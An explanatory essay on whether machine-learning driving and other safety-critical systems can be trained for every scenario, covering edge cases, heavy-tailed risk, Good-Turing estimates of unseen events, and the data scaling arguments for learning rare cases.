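# Can an AI System Be Trained for Every Scenario It Could Meet in Transport and Other Safety-Critical Work?

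## What does it mean to train a system for every scenario?

Driverless cars, many medical imaging programs and some experimental systems for trains and aircraft depend on machine learning. Instead of writing a rule for each situation, engineers give a program many examples, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples well. The resulting system works best in situations that resemble the examples. But different situations keep arising on roads and in hospitals, and in safety-critical work a wrong output can injure or kill someone. This is why people ask whether training could ever cover every situation, though they often mean different things by "cover".

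In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (July 2026), the engineer Phil Koopman described a case that shows the differences. A driverless car approaches a stop sign, and a person has a hand on the pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the person is probably a pedestrian, and the car should stop, let them cross if they want to, and drive on. If the pole is loose, the person is a road worker, and the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

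Everything in the picture is ordinary, and any good data set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs. The right action depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground or held by a person, and the car may have to infer this from weak clues, such as a high-visibility jacket, roadworks that may be out of sight round a corner, or a pole whose foot rests on the road surface. Koopman finds the same problem near schools, where a stop paddle means "stay stopped" when someone holds it out but means nothing when it hangs loosely at their side.

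A rare situation, then, can be a new combination of familiar things. Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew a contrasting example in February 2026: a person walking down the street with a disco ball. An engineer who searches recordings for strange objects will find the disco ball and miss the road worker, who matters more to the driving. *nuReasoning* (2026), a data set of rare driving clips, counts a clip as high-value only if its unusual element clearly changes what the vehicle must do, for instance by making it brake, yield or take another route. Under that rule, a clip of the person with the disco ball may well not count as high-value.

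### Three readings of the question

"Can a system be trained for every scenario?" can mean any of these:

1. Instance coverage: every concrete situation that the system will ever meet appears in its training data.
2. Type coverage: every type of situation appears there, in enough examples to learn from.
3. Acceptable behaviour: the system behaves acceptably in every situation it meets, whether or not the training data held anything like it.

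Instance coverage and type coverage are claims about data, while acceptable behaviour is a claim about what the vehicle does on the road. A driver who copes with something entirely new behaves acceptably without coverage. Coverage also does not guarantee acceptable behaviour. Tech Brew noted that robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, have had trouble around school buses, which are too common to count as a rare situation. Each of the three claims therefore needs its own evidence.

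Regulators have not asked for instance coverage. *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), from the French transport ministry's road directorate, DGITM, describes European and UN work as aiming at "the widest possible range of reasonably foreseeable situations" that a system may encounter where it operates. That is close to type coverage, but it applies to the scenarios used to demonstrate safety and leaves the training data to the manufacturer. The first global rules for fully automated driving, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, focus on behaviour. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a system must match or exceed a competent human driver, and its manufacturer must provide evidence of this from simulation, track tests and road trials.

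### Scenarios, edge cases and distributions

Engineers define a scene as a snapshot of the surroundings, the other actors and the relations among them, and a scenario as a sequence of scenes over time. The difference matters in the road worker's case because a single frame may not show whether the sign is about to turn.

Scenarios also come at three levels of detail, and *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) gives examples of each. A functional scenario is described in words, such as "the car drives on a straight road at high speed". A logical scenario replaces the words with ranges, such as a speed between 10 and 20 metres per second. A concrete scenario fixes every value, such as a speed of exactly 15 metres per second. Recorded driving contains only concrete scenarios, which people or software later assign to types.

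Instance coverage applies to concrete scenarios, and it fails as a literal goal. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) points out that one logical scenario can produce infinitely many concrete ones, depending on how finely one divides the ranges. Type coverage applies to functional or logical scenarios and looks more manageable, but it is only as good as the list of types. For example, "The car approaches a stop sign with a person beside it" is a reasonable functional scenario, but it includes both the pedestrian and the road worker holding a sign. A company could collect ten thousand clips of pedestrians and mark the scenario as covered without having a single recording of a hand-held sign.

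Koopman defines an edge case for driverless vehicles as a situation that is missing from the training data or under-represented there, however common it looks to a person. This is more useful than the everyday sense of something odd or extreme. His examples include heavy parkas in summer, and high-visibility vests when the company's test cars had avoided construction zones. His own team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor roadworks. By this definition, the same event can be an edge case for one company's cars and routine for another's.

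Koopman goes further and holds that any mistake by a vehicle without an equipment defect shows, by definition, that it met an edge case. This definition is best avoided, because someone can check whether a situation is under-represented by counting examples in the data, without looking at how the vehicle behaved. If every mistake proves a gap in the data, then "the data cover everything" and "the system makes no mistakes" mean the same thing, and nobody could test whether better coverage leads to fewer mistakes.

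A related term, out-of-distribution, describes an input that differs statistically from the training data. Koopman illustrates it with a system that has learned from dry roads and wet roads. A damp road after the rain has stopped lies between the two, and the system may treat it arbitrarily as dry or as wet. A frozen or flooded road lies far outside both, and the system has no basis for a response. A patch of oil on dry tarmac is a less obvious case. It belongs to the ordinary conditions that the data were meant to represent, but it is so rare that the sample missed it.

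The research literature describes the same idea as a gap between two distributions. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025), which uses "corner case" to mean edge case, compares a "target" distribution, which spans all possible driving scenarios, with the "observed" distribution in the collected training data. The paper distinguishes new objects in a familiar-looking scene from changes in the scene's appearance. The road worker doesn't fit easily into either category. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, uses a broader classification that covers the hand-held stop sign, because it also includes rare scene configurations and safety-critical interactions.

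Generalisation is correct behaviour on inputs that were not in the training data. Every working driving model generalises to some extent, because no two camera images are identical. The dispute is over how far models generalise. They certainly generalise from one pedestrian to another, but perhaps not from a fixed sign to a hand-held one.

The last basic term, the operational design domain (ODD), limits what "every" covers. It is the set of conditions for which the makers designed a system. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the field's standard vocabulary, gives the example of a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. That vehicle needs to cope with every scenario it could meet under those conditions, but it doesn't need to handle a motorway. A narrower ODD makes all three readings easier to satisfy, but not trivial. In another of the standard's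 examples, a driverless vehicle meets unannounced roadworks inside its ODD, and a road worker with a sign could appear in almost any city that a robotaxi serves.

### Training, testing and verification

Companies train driving models in two main ways, often in combination. In imitation learning, engineers record human drivers' actions and the car's sensor data at each moment. The model takes in the sensor data and outputs a path or a control action. The algorithm measures how far this differs from what the human did, then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average difference. Because the difference is averaged, a situation that fills one recorded moment in a million gets a millionth of the weight, and a model can score very well while getting it wrong. Engineers can repeat rare clips to give them more weight, but only clips they have and have recognised as important.

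In reinforcement learning, the model drives in a simulated world and receives a reward, such as points for progress and a large penalty for a collision. Over many attempts, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that it more often chooses actions that earn a higher reward. Training can include crashes that no company would stage on a real street. But it covers only situations the simulator can produce, and the model learns to maximise the reward its developers specified.

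Testing does not change the model's parameters. Engineers run the trained system through chosen scenarios and record what it does. The same rare cases can be used for training or testing, and *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025), a literature review, lists these as separate uses. But if the model has already trained on a clip, a good result on that clip may show only that it has fitted the clip.

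Verification, in the broad engineering sense, is any check, including testing, that a product meets its written requirements. Formal verification is much stricter, because it requires a mathematical proof that a system, or a model of it, meets a written specification for all inputs in a defined set.

To train the car to respond to the road worker, engineers might add five thousand clips of hand-held signs to its training data. They might test it on two hundred approaches kept out of that data. Passing them all would be evidence that the car can handle those approaches and, less directly, similar ones. A proof might establish that the car never pulls away while its perception software reports a sign showing "stop", at any speed and distance within stated limits. The proof would cover every such case, but it would not show that the software reports the sign correctly.

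### Who has to respond to the unexpected

How much depends on training also varies with who must act when it falls short. SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, according to how the work is divided between the person and the system:

- Level 0, no automation: the human driver does all the driving and responds to everything, though the car may warn or brake for a moment.
- Level 1, driver assistance: the system either steers or controls speed. The driver does the rest, watches the road and responds.
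- Level 2, partial automation: the system does both, and the driver still has to watch the road and respond.
- Level 3, conditional automation: the system drives and watches the road. A person need not watch, but must take over when the system asks or when the vehicle has evidently failed.
- Level 4, high automation: the system drives and must also deal with its own failures and limits, inside its ODD.
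- Level 5, full automation: as Level 4, with no ODD to restrict it.

A robotaxi that carries passengers around a fixed part of a city is a Level 4 system. If it cannot continue, it must reach a minimal risk condition, such as being stopped at the roadside. A remote assistant may advise it, but the vehicle still does the driving. If it meets a road worker in a situation it was not trained for, it has to handle the situation or recognise that it cannot, whereas at Level 2 the driver is formally responsible for responding.

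The levels describe the roles that designers intend, not how well anyone performs them, so a Level 4 label is no evidence of acceptable behaviour. Even Level 5 does not cover literally every scenario. The standard defines it by the on-road situations that a human driver could manage, which excludes a road under two metres of water.

### Why rare events weigh so much

For many uses of machine learning, a model that handles the common cases is good enough. A film recommender that fails on one request in a million has hurt nobody. Safety engineers have to count differently, because their measure is expected harm: for each kind of event, how often it occurs multiplied by how much harm it does, with the products then added up over all kinds. In symbols,

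H = f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + f₃s₃ + …

where f is the number of harmful events of one kind per mile and s is the average severity of that kind. For a medical device the unit might be patients treated instead of miles.

Koopman compares fatal crashes to lottery jackpots. Someone who tried to learn the payouts of the American Powerball lottery from a million tickets would probably never see the grand prize, the most important outcome. He adds that the odds of dying in a crash in one mile of driving roughly match the odds of winning that prize with three tickets. At odds of 1 in 292,201,338 per ticket, that is about one death per 97 million miles.

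Suppose a fleet has a minor scrape every 100,000 miles, costing $5,000, and a fatal crash every 97 million miles, and an analyst values a death at $10 million. The scrapes then cost 5 cents a mile and the deaths about 10 cents, so fatal crashes account for about twice the harm even though they are nearly a thousand times rarer.

Now suppose that the deaths come from a thousand different kinds of event, all equally likely. Each kind occurs once in 97 billion miles and adds only about a hundredth of a cent per mile, but the total is still 10 cents. Engineers say a distribution has a long tail or heavy tail when many very unlikely kinds of event together account for much of the risk. A team that completely eliminated one of the thousand kinds would reduce deaths by 0.1 per cent.

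## How many scenarios are there, and how rare are the dangerous ones?

That calculation used an invented figure of a thousand kinds of fatal event. Whether a developer could work through all the real kinds depends on how many there are and how often each occurs.

The usual estimate of the length comes from multiplication. Describe a street scene by twenty attributes, such as the weather, the road layout and what the nearest pedestrian is doing, and allow five values for each. The number of combinations is

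5²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10¹³

or about 95 trillion. A simulator that ran one combination per second would need about three million years. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, give the general rule: the number of possible states is the product of the numbers of values, so every new attribute multiplies the total. A twenty-first attribute with five values would raise the running time to fifteen million years.

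This number overstates the difficulty, though. Some combinations cannot occur, such as heavy snow at 35°C, and many others differ only in ways that don't affect the driving, such as the colour of a parked van. Pal and colleagues call what remains the effective state space, and it can be far smaller than the full number of combinations. A model that generalises also doesn't need an example of every combination. Instance coverage is therefore impossible, but type coverage may still be possible.

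### Covering pairs instead of combinations

Software testers have long handled this kind of explosion with combinatorial testing. Its simplest form, pairwise testing, requires only that every pair of values from different attributes appear together in at least one test, rather than every combination of all twenty attributes. Twenty attributes form 190 pairs, and each has 25 possible pairs of values, which makes 4,750 pairs of values to cover. Each test sets all twenty attributes and so covers 190 of them, which means at least 25 tests are needed. In practice, a few dozen are enough.

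Pairwise testing assumes that one or two conditions together trigger most faults. Some perception faults seem to fit this assumption. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a talk at a NASA workshop, showed software that failed to detect a person standing next to a light pole. A pairwise test set would include that case if someone had listed "next to a pole" as a possible value.

Pairwise tests can miss faults that need three conditions. Suppose a car misreads a hand-held stop sign only when the roadworks are out of sight and the worker has no high-visibility jacket. Pairwise tests will include any two of these conditions together, but not necessarily all three. Any three attributes have 125 combinations of values, and 50 tests can cover at most 50 of them, so at least 60 per cent of all three-way combinations are never tested. Three-way testing can cover all 142,500 combinations in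 a few hundred tests, but it can still miss faults that need four conditions.

The main problem is the list of attributes, because tests vary only the attributes that someone listed. The number of tests is a smaller problem, since a few hundred simulated tests cost little. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, give an example from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. An expert asked why lidar misses objects might name cut-off outlines, reflections and objects that block the view, but never think of dense traffic.

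Each value on the list also covers endless different inputs. A neural network may detect one "pedestrian in rain" and miss the next, so a single passed test is weak evidence that it can handle that combination. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that the possibilities are practically infinite at the level of pixels, and that nobody can specify a driving domain in that much detail.

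Speeds, distances and sun angles vary continuously, and dividing each into five values is a convenience. Timing matters just as much. A car at 15 metres per second covers three metres in a fifth of a second, so a cyclist who pulls out a fifth of a second earlier can turn a near miss into a collision. Scenarios also branch as they unfold. If one other driver has five choices each second, ten seconds allow nearly ten million sequences, and dividing the time into shorter steps increases that number without limit.

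The full space of scenarios is therefore infinite, and any finite list is a grouping that people or software have chosen. A useful grouping may still exist. Whether a developer can learn it by driving depends on whether the probability is concentrated in a few common kinds of scenario or spread over a great many rare ones.

### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Koopman addressed this in a 2018 position paper, *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*. His blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) explains that the paper criticizes a development process he calls drive/fail/fix, in which developers drive until something goes wrong, fix it, and continue driving. He argues that this process may never reach acceptable safety if the surprises have a heavy tail.

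In his NASA talk, he compared two hypothetical vehicles that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Each has completed a billion miles of testing, which he equates to about 25 round trips on every road in the world. The first vehicle faces 100 kinds of surprise, so its testers have seen each kind about ten times and, with luck, have fixed them all. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once in 100 billion miles. Its testers have seen about 1 per cent of them, and fixing those has lengthened the average gap between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

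A short formula covers both cases and everything between them. Let kind i turn up at random at an average rate of λᵢ per mile, and assume that engineers fix each kind perfectly the first time they see it. The chance that kind i has not turned up after T miles is exp(−λᵢT), and only kinds that have not turned up can still cause a surprise. The remaining rate of surprises per mile is, on average,

R(T) = Σ λᵢ · exp(−λᵢT)

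where Σ means the sum over all kinds.

Suppose two fleets both start at one surprise per 10,000 miles. In the first, the surprises come from 10 equally likely kinds, so each kind occurs on average once every 100,000 miles. In the second, they come from 100,000 equally likely kinds, so each kind occurs on average once every billion miles.

| Miles driven | Miles per surprise with 10 kinds | Miles per surprise with 100,000 kinds |
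|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 27,000 | 10,001 |
| 1 million | 220 million | 10,010 |
| 1 billion | practically no surprises left | 27,000 |
| 10 billion | practically no surprises left | 220 million |

After a million miles, the ten-kind fleet's rate has fallen to about 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ surprises per mile. By then, the 100,000-kind fleet's engineers have made about a hundred repairs, ten times as many as the ten-kind fleet's engineers, but have cut their fleet's rate by only 0.1 per cent.

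Real surprises are not equally likely, and a mix of common and rare kinds shows why people speak of a "ceiling". Suppose 10 kinds of surprise account for half of the initial rate and 100,000 kinds account for the other half. In the first million miles the common kinds almost disappear, and the average distance between surprises doubles to about 20,000 miles. The second million miles adds less than 1 per cent to that distance. A team that judged its prospects by the first million miles would greatly overestimate its later progress.

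Rare failures also limit a system's commercial value. According to *What’s Hard About Long Tails?*, a car that needs a human to prevent an accident on one trip in a hundred delivers very little of the value of a fully self-driving one, and fixing problems as they come up solves only the easy ones. The essay allows one exception, when someone else can take on the extreme cases, as when a fire insurer leaves its most extreme losses to the government. A robotaxi company can partly do the same with remote assistants, as long as the car detects that it needs one.

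The formula assumes that every repair works the first time, which is optimistic, and that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise, which is pessimistic. If training on hand-held stop signs also teaches a car to understand a school crossing guard's paddle, the two count as one kind. Koopman accepts in his post that generalising from recorded drives to whole classes of unusual situation will help. The relevant count is therefore how many kinds a given model has to learn separately, and it could be smaller for a better model on the same streets.

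### Estimating what is missing

A developer cannot work out from the overall failure rate which of the two fleets it has. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues report in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* that test cars in California drove 1,116,605 autonomous miles between 2014 and 2017 and had 5,328 disengagements, in which the automation stopped driving and a person took over. That is about one every 210 miles, and ten causes or five thousand could have produced the same figure. To find out which, someone has to sort the events into kinds and count how often each kind repeats.

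The simplest way to estimate how common each kind is would be to divide its count by the total. But as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains, this shares out all the probability among kinds already seen and leaves none for the rest. The statistician I. J. Good published a better method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of an unseen kind is

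f₁ / n

where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why it works, pick any event in the log and imagine that it had come last. It would have been new at that moment only if its kind appears nowhere else in the log, and f₁ / n is the share of events for which that is true.

The estimate also follows from the formula for surprises. A kind with rate λᵢ turns up exactly once in T miles with probability λᵢT · exp(−λᵢT). Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds seen exactly once, and dividing by T gives R(T), the rate of surprises still to come. A developer can therefore estimate R(T) by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the miles driven, without knowing how many kinds exist or how rare each one is.

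After a million miles, the 100,000-kind fleet has logged about a hundred surprises, almost certainly all different. Counting the situations seen only once gives an estimate of one surprise per 10,000 miles, which is correct. The ten-kind fleet has met each of its situations about ten times, if its engineers keep logging them after the repair, so it probably has none that were seen only once. Its estimate is then zero, which is too optimistic. With no situations seen only once in a million miles, the team can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the remaining rate is below roughly three per million miles, which is far short of a proof of 4.5 × 10⁻⁹.

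*Forking* (2026) tested the method on text, where estimates are easy to check against fresh data. It used the training text alone to estimate how often a familiar run of words would continue in a way not found in that text. The estimates were between 0.86 and 0.94 of the measured rate. An error of that size wouldn't matter much to a developer who wants to know whether to expect ten kinds of surprise or 100,000.

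A more serious difficulty is that someone has to decide what counts as a kind. Pal and colleagues, who propose using Good-Turing estimation to check machine-learning systems before release, worked with recordings from body-worn motion sensors. One set of recordings had 14 states when sorted by activity alone, 44 when the sensor's tilt was added, and 78 when the intensity of movement was added as well. The share of the data in states with few examples rose with each step. With a still finer division, about 95 per cent of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. They found about the same share in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis.

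The 95 per cent figure is weak evidence about the world, because Pal and colleagues calculated it from raw frequencies in their samples, without the Good-Turing correction, and 275 admissions spread over detailed diagnosis codes will leave most codes nearly empty. But the effect of finer sorting is general. If a developer splits "person beside a stop sign" into pedestrians and road workers, a kind with hundreds of sightings may become two kinds, one of them seen only once, which raises the estimate.

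In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) applied a related method, based on the coupon collector's problem, to driving. The problem is to work out how many packets a collector must buy to own every card in a set. The researchers took three-second clips from drone recordings of German motorways, had a neural network sort them into 64, 128 or 253 categories, and added one imaginary, unseen category. If that category makes up 1 clip in 100,000, a data set needs about 300,000 clips to have a 95 per cent chance of containing every category, far more than the 9,841 in their training set.

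A category with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 three-second clips would occur about once in 83 hours of driving, or about 5,000 miles at 60 miles per hour. Deaths are far rarer, at about one in 97 million miles. The categories' frequencies also differ from those in ordinary traffic, because Roßberg and colleagues balanced the clips so that changing lane to the left, changing lane to the right and staying in lane were about equally common. Their results still show the same dependence on sorting. For an imaginary category of 1 in 1,000, the required number of clips rose from about 3,900 with 64 categories to about 36,000 with 253, since finer sorting creates rarer categories.

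A developer can use the method to calculate how much data it needs to observe a category of a given frequency. The method does not estimate the combined probability of rarer categories, which is the purpose of Good-Turing estimation.

### Is driving known to be heavy-tailed?

*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026), a project of Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University of Applied Sciences, provides the best public count of rare things on the road. The team combined 423,798 images from eleven driving data sets, and people searched every image for 90 rare classes of object and scene, including wheelchairs, deer, fire engines and people on crutches. The work took eight months. Several earlier collections of unusual scenes selected their images first, which makes rare things look more common than they are.

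Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 images open to developers, or less than about one in 1,400. Some appear in fewer than 50, or less than one in 6,900. Only one of the eleven source data sets, a collection of traffic-sign images, contains all 90 classes. The parts of the widely used nuScenes data set that the project searched contain 56.

These counts are consistent with a long tail, but they do not establish one among the most dangerous scenarios. Embacher and colleagues chose the 90 classes in advance, so the images cannot be used to estimate how many other classes exist. The classes are also mostly single objects. The list includes construction workers but not Koopman's example of a construction worker holding a stop sign, so that combination was not counted. An object that appears in one image in 7,000 is also far more common than a fatal crash.

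Some of the rarity also comes from how companies collect data. In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) compared seven public driving data sets recorded by specially equipped fleets and judged that only one, with 12 hours of driving, contained long-tail scenes. Fleets are expensive to run and cover few cities, and Ghosh and colleagues say that fleet recordings under-represent settings such as work zones. They assembled 4,244 work-zone scenes in 17 American cities from ordinary dashcam videos. A company's training data may therefore include few roadworks, even though its cars will meet them every day.

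Koopman himself has been careful on this point. He put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on a 2018 slide, and his 2026 essay says a heavy tail should be expected but offers no measurement. He supports this with a list of examples, including several from Pittsburgh, where residents put chairs in the street to reserve parking spaces, students run across a busy road from the bus just before lectures begin, and drivers turning left go ahead of oncoming traffic when the light turns green. Anyone who drives in another city could add to the list, which is an informal reason to believe in the tail.

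A heavy tail of dangerous situations is therefore a well-supported assumption, but the public data sets aren't enough to measure how heavy that tail is. Fleet operators are in a much better position to measure it. An operator could sort its surprises into kinds, publish how many kinds it had seen exactly once, and show whether that number per million miles was falling. Critics would then argue about the sorting, but they would have data to work with.

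### New kinds keep arriving

All these estimates assume that the distribution of scenarios does not change while the fleet samples it. Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch cite electric scooters as an example of such a change. Nobody had foreseen them, many data sets did not contain them, and a detector trained on those data would generally label a scooter rider as a pedestrian. A car that predicts walking pace for someone on a scooter may pull out in front of them. Adee and colleagues note more generally that new problem conditions can emerge even if the original list was sufficient.

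This limits how far drive/fail/fix can reduce surprises, even with perfect repairs. Suppose twenty new kinds of hazard appear in a fleet's cities each year and stay there. A car has to encounter each kind once before anyone can repair the response, so in the long run the fleet meets twenty new kinds a year, however rare each one is. At 100 million miles a year, that is one every five million miles. A fleet that drove twice as far would meet new kinds half as often per mile, but would still meet twenty a year.

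Old driving logs also become less useful as the world changes. A Good-Turing estimate from last year's drives gives the chance of meeting something new on last year's streets, so it will be too low if a new kind of vehicle has arrived since. For this reason, ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, requires manufacturers to keep watching for new risks after their vehicles enter service.

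## Does collecting more data close the gaps?

The estimates so far assume that a kind of event is dealt with once a fleet has met it and engineers have repaired the response. With a learned system, one encounter may change very little. A car can record a road worker's hand-held stop sign, and engineers can add the clip to the training data, yet a car running the next version of the model may still drive past the worker. The driving needed to handle a rare case therefore depends on both how much driving it takes to record one example and how many examples the model needs before its behaviour changes.

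### The curse of rarity

At each training step, the algorithm takes a batch of examples and calculates how every parameter should change to reduce the error on each one. The set of changes for one example is its gradient. The algorithm averages the gradients in the batch and moves the parameters slightly in that direction. The batch average is only an estimate of the average over all driving, and its variance measures how far it tends to be from that overall average.

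*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) examines this estimate when only a tiny share of the examples matters for safety. It divides driving into normal events, whose gradients cancel out on average, and critical events such as crashes and near misses, which carry all the useful information. If one example in a million is critical, 999 in 1,000 batches of 1,000 examples contain no critical event. Each of those batches still changes the parameters, but in directions unrelated to safety.

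The variance of the estimate is σ²/n, where n is the number of examples and σ² is the variance of a single example's gradient. If someone could recognise the normal examples and set their gradients to zero, the average would stay the same, because those gradients cancel out, but the variance would fall. Liu and Feng prove that if normal and critical gradients are about equally large, the variance falls to at most ρ times its original value, where ρ is the share of critical events. If ρ is one in a million, a developer who keeps the normal examples needs a million times as many examples for an equally precise estimate.

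The number of variables makes this worse. Engineers have long used importance sampling to study rare events, which means simulating them more often than they occur and then correcting for this in the calculation. But Liu and Feng point out that the variance of this method can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and a street scene has a great many. Most tests of this kind therefore handle only short scenes with a few road users.

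Liu and Feng justify the condition that gradients are equally large mainly for the start of training, when the parameters are still random. Once a model predicts ordinary driving well, ordinary examples should produce small gradients and so little noise. The curse lasts through training only if something keeps those gradients large.

### Why one sighting may not be enough

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), both of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, propose in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that ambiguity is such a cause. A driver approaching a slower car may reasonably brake or change lane, but the recording shows only one of these. Training on each recording therefore shifts the model towards the option that driver took, even if the model already gives each option exactly the right probability.

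They analyse a small artificial problem. Nine in ten examples are of one common type with two equally correct answers, and a coin flip decides which answer appears in the data. The other tenth are many rare cases, each with one correct answer. A simple network is trained on one example at a time by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the most basic form of the training procedure.

Take one rare case that appears with probability p. Each appearance pushes the network's parameters in the direction that encodes the right answer, and all these pushes agree. After T steps the signal has grown to about

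p · T

The common examples push too. Their pushes are as likely to go one way as the other, so they add up like the steps of a drunkard, whose distance from the lamp post grows with the square root of the number of steps. Only part of each push falls along the direction that matters for the rare case. In a space of d dimensions that part is about 1/√d of the whole, so after T steps the noise is about

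√(T/d)

Dividing the signal by the noise gives p√(Td). For the network to learn the case reliably, this ratio must reach at least about 1, which requires

T ≈ 1/(d · p²)

The network first encounters the case after about 1/p steps. If p is one in a million and d is 1,000, that is about a million steps, but learning the case takes a billion, by which time the network has encountered it a thousand times. If each step uses one second of driving, the network needs 278 hours of driving to encounter the case once and 278,000 hours to learn it.

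The gap is wider for a case a hundred times rarer. The network would first meet it after about 28,000 hours, but learning it would take 100,000 sightings, which would require 2.8 billion hours. The Waymo data set discussed below, with 447,000 hours of driving, would contain such a case about 16 times.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua get from single cases to an overall error rate by assuming a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common rare case has a probability proportional to i^(−β). A smaller β means a heavier tail. The argument below leaves out constants.

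1. The network learns the more common cases first. When it has learned the first i of them, its error rate ε is the combined probability of the rest, which is about i^(1−β).
2. Solving for i gives i ≈ ε^(−1/(β−1)).
3. The next case to learn therefore has probability p ≈ i^(−β) ≈ ε^(β/(β−1)).
4. Putting this p into 1/(d · p²) gives T ≈ 1/(d · ε^(2β/(β−1))).

Turned round, the error rate falls in proportion to T^(−(β−1)/(2β)). The exponent is 1/4 for β = 2 and 0.1 for β = 1.25.

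Part of the slowness comes from noise. Without noise, one sighting would be enough, so T would be 1/p instead of 1/(d · p²), and following the same steps, each exponent would double.

| | β = 2 | β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent if one sighting is enough | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Data needed to halve the error | 4 times as much | 32 times as much |
| Exponent with noise from ambiguous examples | 0.25 | 0.1 |
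| Data needed to halve the error | 16 times as much | 1,024 times as much |

A heavy tail of rare cases makes progress slow even for a perfect learner, because the fleet has to encounter the cases first. Noise squares the multiple of data required, so an improvement that would take 10 times as much data without noise takes 100 times as much with it.

### How well does the argument hold up?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua support the figure of 0.1 with a measurement from language models. They write that under the "Chinchilla law" error falls with the amount of data at an exponent below 0.1, so that a hundredfold reduction would take 10²⁰ times as much data. The published law has a different exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model, fitted

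L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where L is the model's average prediction error (its loss), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. The data exponent is 0.28.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that the program used for that fit had stopped too early and that the stated margins of error were implausibly narrow. But a separate fit to some of the Chinchilla data, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), gave 0.353, which is even further from 0.1.

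The older paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) does report exponents below 0.1, about 0.095 for data and 0.076 for model size. These conflict with the Chinchilla exponents less than they seem to, because Kaplan and colleagues fitted curves that fall towards zero, while the Chinchilla formula has a floor of 1.69, the part of the loss that no amount of data removes. For a very large model, the Chinchilla formula gives a total loss of 2.93 at a billion tokens and 2.34 at ten billion. A curve without a floor would describe that drop with an exponent of about 0.1.

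Only the part above the floor is relevant to safety. The floor reflects choices that nobody could predict, and failing to predict which of two safe lanes a driver will take hurts no one. With an exponent of 0.28, cutting the data term a hundredfold takes about 14 million times as much data. This is thirteen orders of magnitude less than Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua claim, but still far more than any company could collect by driving.

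The corrected exponent does not refute their theory, which gives 0.25 for β = 2, the value they call typical of natural language. But it does show how loosely the theory is tied to evidence. Nobody has measured β for driving scenarios, and almost any exponent below a half corresponds to some β. Other theories also account for slow scaling. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponents of small language models from two measured properties of text, with no adjustable parameters. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) treats power laws in the data as a popular explanation rather than an established one.

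The derivation also depends on the training method. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with AdamW, a variant of the widely used Adam method, which adjusts each parameter's step size separately. Kunstner and colleagues (2024) found in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* that plain SGD learns rare classes slowly and that Adam has much less of this problem. They didn't study noise from ambiguous labels, so Adam may fix the slow learning caused by rarity but not the slow learning caused by that noise.

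The obstacle Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe is a limit of SGD on a particular network. They call it "information-theoretic", which would mean that no learning method could get round it, but each rare case in their example has one fixed answer, so a program that stored every rare example in a table would know the answer after a single sighting. The limit also depends heavily on d, and they don't say what d would be in a real driving model. If d were 50,000, roughly the number of pixels in a small image, the 100,000 sightings in the example above would fall to 2,000.

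Two further assumptions matter for driving. The first is that all the noise comes from ambiguity in common examples. This suits a model that imitates human manoeuvres, but it suits a pedestrian detector much less, because whether a person is in the road usually has one right answer, and the corrections fade once the detector gives it. The second is that the rare cases have nothing in common. Their answers may be chosen at random, so a model that had learned from a road worker's sign would get no help with a school crossing guard's paddle. How well real models generalise between such cases probably matters more than any of the constants.

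Mobileye has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it competes with companies that rely on a single end-to-end model, one learned network that turns sensor data into driving decisions. *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), which Mobileye published on the same day as the analysis, announces a tool for finding rare cases and describes the company's "Compound AI" design, which uses end-to-end models as components of a larger system. This interest doesn't make the mathematics wrong, but the analysis reports no experiment on a driving model, which anyone relying on its numbers would want.

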